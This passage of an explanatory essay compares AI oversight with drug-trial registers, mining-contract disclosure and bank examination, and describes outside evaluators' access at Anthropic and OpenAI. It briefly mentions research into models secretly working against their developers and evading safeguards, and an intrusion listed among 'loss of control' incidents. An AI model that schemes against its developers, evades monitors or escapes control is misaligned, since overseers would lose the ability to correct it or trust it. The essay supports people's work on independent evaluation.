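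The tracker checks only whether results exist, not whether they are accurate, and it relies on dates that sponsors enter themselves. It also depends on how officials interpret the law. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the government had wrongly excused some trials completed before January 2017. The study had not counted those trials. The tracker's totals change as trials fall due, so any quoted total needs a date.

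The site also estimates that the government could have collected billions of dollars in fines, but that figure overstates what the FDA gave up. The law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for the violations in one case. The FDA can add up to $10,000 a day only after the sponsor has ignored a formal notice for 30 days. Both amounts rise with inflation. The FDA sent the first of these notices in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful and had fined nobody.

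A list of overdue trials can still be useful when nobody imposes fines, if someone with influence acts on it. In January 2019 Norman Lamb, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to British universities about missing results listed on the Oxford team's similar European tracker. He warned that the committee might question universities that failed to improve. The universities' reporting rose sharply over the next two years.

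### What an AI register would have to list

A register for AI would have to list models before their release. Each entry would need the developer's name, an identifier for the model, and the date its training passed a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53. It would also need the dates of first internal use and public release, and each document the developer owes, with its due date. With such a register, monitors could have found OpenAI's apparently late European training-data summaries through a simple search.

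Developers would also have to register models they never release, or the register would have the same gap that hid the Paxil trials. In November 2026 METR reported on four unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An outsider counting system cards would have missed all of them. One was from 2022, and Anthropic finished training the other three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October.

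Deciding what counts as one model is harder than deciding what counts as one trial, because a developer may keep training a model and release several versions. OpenAI has already published one training-data summary to cover all later releases of GPT-6 Astra. Some promises also have no due date. Anthropic's promise to delay development depends on what its competitors do, so a register's staff could record the wording but could not work out when the promise had come due.

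Trial sponsors also have to name their main outcome in advance, which gives readers something to compare with the results. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. A register could show that a risk assessment was missing, but not that a published one was sound.

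### Publishing oil and mining contracts

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) is an international body that governments, companies and campaign groups run together. Countries choose whether to join, but members must follow its standard. They must publish the full text, including annexes, of any contract or licence granted, signed or amended since 1 January 2021. The standard only encourages them to publish earlier contracts.

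Members should also list every active contract, mark the ones they have not published, and explain what prevents publication. A monitor can then ask for a particular unpublished contract. By contrast, the US databases leave out many of the Pentagon's AI agreements altogether.

Companies and governments had often agreed to keep older contracts confidential. In *Contracts Confidential* (2009), Peter Rosenblum and Susan Maples reviewed more than 150 contracts and related documents and found that the confidentiality clauses were fairly standard and usually allowed disclosure if the law required it or both sides agreed. A government could therefore pass a disclosure law or ask the company for consent. Companies that signed contracts after the EITI set its deadline knew in advance that the text was likely to become public.

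Don Hubert and Rob Pitman found in *Past the Tipping Point?* (2017) that more than half of EITI member countries had published at least some contracts, but few had done so systematically. The EITI checks members periodically and can suspend or remove a country that falls short. It cannot impose fines, and governments that don't want to disclose information can leave.

There is little evidence that publishing contracts has hurt companies. The International Monetary Fund's *Guide on Resource Revenue Transparency* (2007) observed that contract terms usually become known within the industry soon after signing, so companies lose little strategic advantage when governments publish them. In December 2017 Guyana published its 2016 agreement with ExxonMobil, which gave the country a 2% royalty and an $18 million signing bonus. Many Guyanese thought the terms were poor, but ExxonMobil kept investing.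 Guyana later set a 10% royalty in its standard terms for new offshore contracts.

That example can't settle the question, because the oil field was so rich that ExxonMobil had strong reason to stay, and the discoveries had also strengthened Guyana's bargaining position. No one has been able to observe the deals that companies may have avoided because they expected publication. Still, after years of disclosure, companies have few clear examples of the harm they predicted.

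The AI agreements most like these are with governments, including the Pentagon's contracts, leases of public land for data centres, and local tax deals for the companies that build them. In each case the public supplies money, land or legal authority, so it has a claim to see the terms. That claim is much weaker for Anthropic's purchases of computing power, because neither side is a government and some of the terms already appear in securities filings.

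A rule like the EITI's would require the Pentagon to publish OpenAI's amendments with their annexes, and to list any it withheld and say why. Reporters would not have needed a lawsuit to find out whether the clause about "minimal refusal rates" was final. Military contracts would need an exception for classified passages, which could cover a lot of text. Prices and technical details may also be more sensitive than a royalty rate, but they are seldom what someone monitoring safety promises most needs.

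### What bank examiners see and keep secret

Examiners work permanently inside the largest US banks. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and makes it a crime to obstruct them. A statute also lets banks show them confidential legal advice without giving up the right to withhold it from others.

Regulators can also act on what examiners find. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that regulators can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force changes in management. In extreme cases they can close the bank, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the CNBC report.

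The public sees very little of bank examiners' work. Examination reports belong to the regulator, banks generally may not disclose them, and the Freedom of Information Act has an exemption for them. Regulators keep the reports confidential because publishing frank criticism could start a run on a bank that might otherwise survive, and because they want bankers to speak openly with examiners. Regulators do publish formal orders, such as the limit on growth that the Federal Reserve imposed on Wells Fargo in 2018. Banks must also publish detailed accounts every quarter.

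When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve revealed this the following month in a review of its own supervision, which also concluded that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix its problems. Until then, depositors and other outsiders could not have known about the warnings or asked why supervisors were moving so slowly.

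AI developers cannot easily defend secrecy with the argument used for banks, that disclosure could cause a run. A developer may lose customers after news of a safety failure, but the news does not make its models more dangerous. Developers have better grounds for secrecy when the information could help an attacker or a competitor.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervision as a precedent. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company compared the team to resident bank examiners but admitted that the comparison was imperfect.

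The six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The statute that protects banks when they share legal advice does not cover a nonprofit evaluator, so Anthropic has a reason to withhold such advice that a bank does not. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, and the company may share details of model architecture after an internal review.

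Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted text. METR had less freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which participating companies approved the non-public information it could disclose. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less freedom. CNA reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish.

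### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. The company announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Its findings, without a company veto but with narrow redactions |
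| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with redactions that can cover the evidence behind its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Its findings, subject to redaction and possible delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Its findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI |
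| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model is rewarded for successful behaviour. METR can choose what to look for within the selected run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

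Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though it says evaluators can ask to speak to others. An employee not on the approved list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would discourage most people from reporting a problem their managers wanted to hide. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds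 of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. thezvi also points out that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious omission for monitors. The assessments may reveal dangerous behaviour in OpenAI's models, but they are not designed to determine whether the company carried out the loss-of-control assessment that SB 53 may have required for GPT-6 Astra.

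Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on METR's earlier investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion and knew what outside evaluators had been asking for. OpenAI says that embedded assessments have no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

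### Who can end the arrangements

OpenAI's pilots are short. Apollo has a six-person team for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second visit of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI can decline to renew a pilot if it dislikes the results.

Amodei described the access Anthropic provides as ongoing, but the company has no legal duty to maintain it. Both developers have signed a White House accord promising to work with independent evaluators, but that pledge is also voluntary and lets them choose a different evaluator. Before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the company could revoke any authority METR had. That is still true, although ending the access now would attract a lot of attention.

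Bank examiners do not need a bank's permission to return. Hill told CNBC that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company selects them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. She also acknowledged that examiners have failed to prevent major bank collapses and that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks. Legal powers alone would not make an AI inspector independent or competent.

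Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Goodfire's position is more awkward because it is assessing a company that reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

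### What METR could check inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, shows what access can add. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. The assessment began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it.

METR could also compare two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

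The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, so a careful reader could not have found a contradiction. But it left out how close and how uncertain the estimate was. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Nobody could have made this finding about a company commitment from the published documents.

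Access does not guarantee a thorough inspection. Three researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones.

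Inspectors without legal powers also depend on the company to show them the right records, while an official with a court order can demand them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the week it announced its evaluators, citing the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce records that it has not approved for any evaluator.

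### What the public cannot check

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot test whether it supports the conclusions.

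Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious, because faster progress elsewhere would increase the danger METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how many were necessary for safety.

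An evaluator that receives confidential information also becomes less open itself. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by codename. METR probably could not get access without such rules, but they make METR harder for outsiders to monitor.

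Companies could reduce this loss by letting a second evaluator read the redacted evidence and publish whether it agrees with the first. The Illinois audits due to start in 2028 may provide a similar check on compliance with safety frameworks. In both cases the public still would not see the evidence itself, whereas it can read trial registers and published mining contracts directly.

| | US drug trials | Oil and mining under the EITI | US banks | AI developers |
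|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of what is owed | Public register from which anyone can calculate due dates | List of active contracts, including unpublished ones | Public schedule for accounts; confidential list of each bank's supervisory problems | No single list; duties are spread across laws, policies, pledges and contracts |
| Default of publication | Results public, usually after a year | Full text public for contracts made or amended since 2021 | Accounts and formal orders public; examination findings secret | Some safety documents public; internal records and most contracts secret |
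| Access to premises | FDA inspectors can visit sponsors and trial sites | None through the EITI | Examiners, by law | Invited evaluators, on terms agreed with the company |
| Penalty | Daily fines after a formal notice, though none by the end of 2024 | Suspension or removal of the country | Fines, restrictions, removal of managers or closure | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53; none for breaking a voluntary pledge |
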